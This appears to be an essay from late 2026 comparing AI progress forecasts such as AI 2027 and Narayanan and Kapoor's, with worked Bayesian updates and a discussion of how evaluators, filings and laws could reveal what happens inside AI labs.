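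Other people who worry about fast progress responded more cautiously. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. It also criticizes forecasters for needing METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. The criticism is fair, because a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction has probably been reacting too slowly.

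The condition about a deliberate slowdown will make the 2027 forecast harder to grade. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. If it or another company pauses training again and no superhuman AI researcher appears, the authors could reasonably say that their forecast was never tested.

### Which of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims have tests

Narayanan and Kapoor never published a month-by-month path to compare with events, so no one can calculate a pace for their forecast. If AI takes 40 years to transform the economy, an average year brings 2.5% of the change, and if it takes 20, an average year brings 5%. One year's data isn't enough to distinguish these rates, so a quiet year doesn't count against their forecast and does little to support it.

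Some of their claims do have dates or tests. The table includes two that they share with the *AI 2027* authors.

| Claim | Date or test | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 will be pretty much like 2025 | End of 2027 | Open. Ordinary firms had changed little, and the labs a great deal. |
| AI will match human experts on the benchmarks that labs cited in 2025 (shared) | 2027 or 2028 | On course, and ahead of most forecasts in mathematics. |
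| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 (shared) | End of 2028 | Open. The *AI 2027* authors now think something similar could well arrive before 2028. |
| AI won't replace software engineers | Employment of engineers | Holding up, on data that mostly predate the newest models. |
| AI won't clearly outdo trained teams of people at political forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interests | Direct comparisons, at any time | Open. |
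| People will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years | 2075, or sooner if AI masters them | Too early to grade. |

The claim about 2027 is the most useful because it can be checked soonest, but it is vague. A hospital administrator might see little difference between the two years, while a researcher at Anthropic might find their workplace unrecognizable. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably judge the claim by changes at the hospital, since their forecast is about effects on society.

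METR's findings cast doubt on another prediction that both camps share. In their joint statement, they expected AI to speed up research, but not dramatically, while people still did part of the work. People still direct the research at Anthropic, and its pace has roughly doubled. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as two years of progress in one. By that standard, the prediction has failed or is close to failing. But the two camps didn't define "dramatically" in their statement, and they may have meant something like tenfold.

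### How other forecasters did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared several groups of forecasters and found that nearly all of them had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

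Many of the figures come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. His own forecasts were mostly higher than the panel's. He expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

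Other forecasts were also too slow. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% task horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians are still checking the proof.

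Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, even though it describes a most likely path rather than a median forecast. Its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Forecasters did well on the economy, however. Most, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and there weren't any. AI models improved quickly while the economy carried on much as before, which is consistent with both *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

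Todd's comparison has limits as a ranking. It covers a handful of questions, and many of them depend on the same surprise, the continuation of a faster trend that began in 2024. A forecaster who guessed right about that would look good on nearly every question. Todd also graded himself, though he plainly reports his failures, such as the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a problem of that kind by December 2027. Nobody on the panel had to forecast whether a lab can pull ahead in secret, and a good record on benchmark scores doesn't show that someone will be right about that.

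### How much a piece of evidence should move someone

Evidence favors one forecast over another only if the first made that evidence more likely. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to the forecast that one lab will use its best AI researchers privately and pull far ahead. Then the Census Bureau reports another year of slow adoption by firms. If the reader thinks this result had a 90% chance if the forecast is right and a 95% chance if it is wrong, the 30% falls to 29%.

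Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would favor the lab picture. Suppose a reader gives that picture a 30% chance, and auditors with full access then report that AI has doubled a lab's pace. The reader thinks this had a 60% chance under the lab picture and a 20% chance otherwise. The odds of 30 to 70 become 30 × 60 to 70 × 20, or 1,800 to 1,400, so the chance of the lab picture rises to 1,800 ÷ 3,200, or 56%.

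Outsiders can't check most of the evidence in METR's report, so it isn't quite that kind of audit. Suppose the reader thinks there is an even chance that METR would have found a doubling whatever was happening, for example because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. The probability of the finding is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 under the lab picture and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 otherwise. On these numbers, the finding raises the chance that the lab picture is right to only 36%, which is 20 percentage points lower than if outsiders could check the report.

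METR's report and Anthropic's system cards and staff surveys all describe the same company over the same months, so counting them as three independent findings would also be a mistake. A reader who did so, and took each to be three times as likely under the lab picture, would give that picture a 92% probability.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the length of real work tasks OpenAI's agents can complete grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied. If such slow growth is half as likely under the lab picture as otherwise, a 30% probability for that picture falls to 18%. Combined with an audited doubling, the same evidence brings the 30% to 39%. Naam also says that the forecasters he criticizes have in many cases been stunningly accurate, and that they had no such data when they built their models.

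A faster pace at one company is also little evidence of who is ahead, since a lead grows only if rivals move more slowly. An audit that found one lab working at four times its old pace and its rivals at 1.5 times theirs would be much stronger evidence for the forecast of a lab that keeps its AI researchers to itself than an audit that found every lab working at twice its old pace.

### What to look for in 2027

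Narayanan and Kapoor have published no numbers for what happens inside labs, so the third column of the table is what their reasoning suggests. They could be wrong about some of what happens inside labs and still be right that the wider economy changes slowly. The thresholds are illustrative.

| What to watch | If one lab is pulling ahead | If progress is gradual and spread is slow | Who could see it |
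|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's pace of improvement, compared with its pace before late 2025 | Passes 3 times and keeps rising | Settles near 2 times, or falls back | Outside evaluators, and in part readers of risk reports |
| How long staff use a model before customers can | Grows from weeks to half a year or more | Stays at weeks | Outside evaluators, and regulators if the law required reports |
| Progress in the first stage of training | One company's curve steepens and leaves the rest behind | The companies' curves stay close together | Anyone, if companies publish the measure OpenAI proposes |
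| How a lab divides its chips | Research takes a growing share while customers wait | Customers take a growing share | Shareholders, if stock filings separate the two |
| Research that AI does without help | Whole projects that expert judges accept | Well-specified tasks, with people judging the results | Outside evaluators, and readers of records like OpenAI's |
| Firms' use of AI | Rises slowly at first | Rises slowly | The Census Bureau |

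The last row is useful mainly as a warning that readers can't use the most regular public statistics to tell the forecasts apart in the next year or two.

### Who can check, and what companies can withhold

Outside evaluators see the most. Rodriguez notes that METR saw test scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. But METR could publish only what Anthropic didn't remove. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it says some of the removed material is hard even to describe without revealing it. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but not whether it would be convincing.

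Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Companies still decide whether to grant such access, though, and one with something to hide could refuse. People who disagree about what is happening inside the labs agree that they need to see more of it. The article quotes a skeptic of an intelligence explosion, who thought METR's report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wants far more and better concrete evidence.

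The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi agrees, adding that Congress should ask for METR's full, unredacted report. A few legislators and their staff could then judge the evidence without revealing it to rivals, though the public would have to trust the legislators as well as METR.

Company risk reports are public, but the company decides what goes into them, and it can leave evidence out without a redaction to show that something is missing. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders couldn't see.

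The August report shows how much this can matter, because its public version was more reassuring than the private one. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought its private estimate, just under a doubling, was more likely to be too high than too low. The public statement may have been true but still left readers with the wrong impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

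Stock filings and calls with investors are a newer source of evidence. Anthropic planned to go public in November 2026, and listed companies regularly report their revenue and spending, as Google's parent company, Alphabet, already does. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases, and that he expected further acceleration over the next year. His remark is not a measurement, and executives have reasons to sound confident to shareholders. Accounts also tend to group costs into broad categories, so if a company moved half its chips from customers to its own AI researchers, the public might see at most a rise in research spending.

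OpenAI's proposed measure would be easier to compare. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published figures that track perplexity and suggested using them to pace the industry. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A company could publish these figures without saying how it achieved them, which answers Anthropic's worry about giving rivals a roadmap.

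Companies could still leave out their newest training runs, and figures from different companies mean little unless every company uses the same test text and keeps it out of its training data.

Laws that require companies to report on their models could reveal how they use them internally, which the other sources mostly miss. The reports would need to include the dates when a company finished training a model, when its staff started using it for research and when customers got it. The laws would also have to cover models that never go on sale, which most current rules leave out. According to Mother Jones, requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and Congress. If companies could report to a regulator in confidence, they would have less reason to leave anything out, but outsiders would learn only what the regulator chose to publish.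 The dates don't reveal research methods, so a regulator could publish them even if it kept everything else secret.
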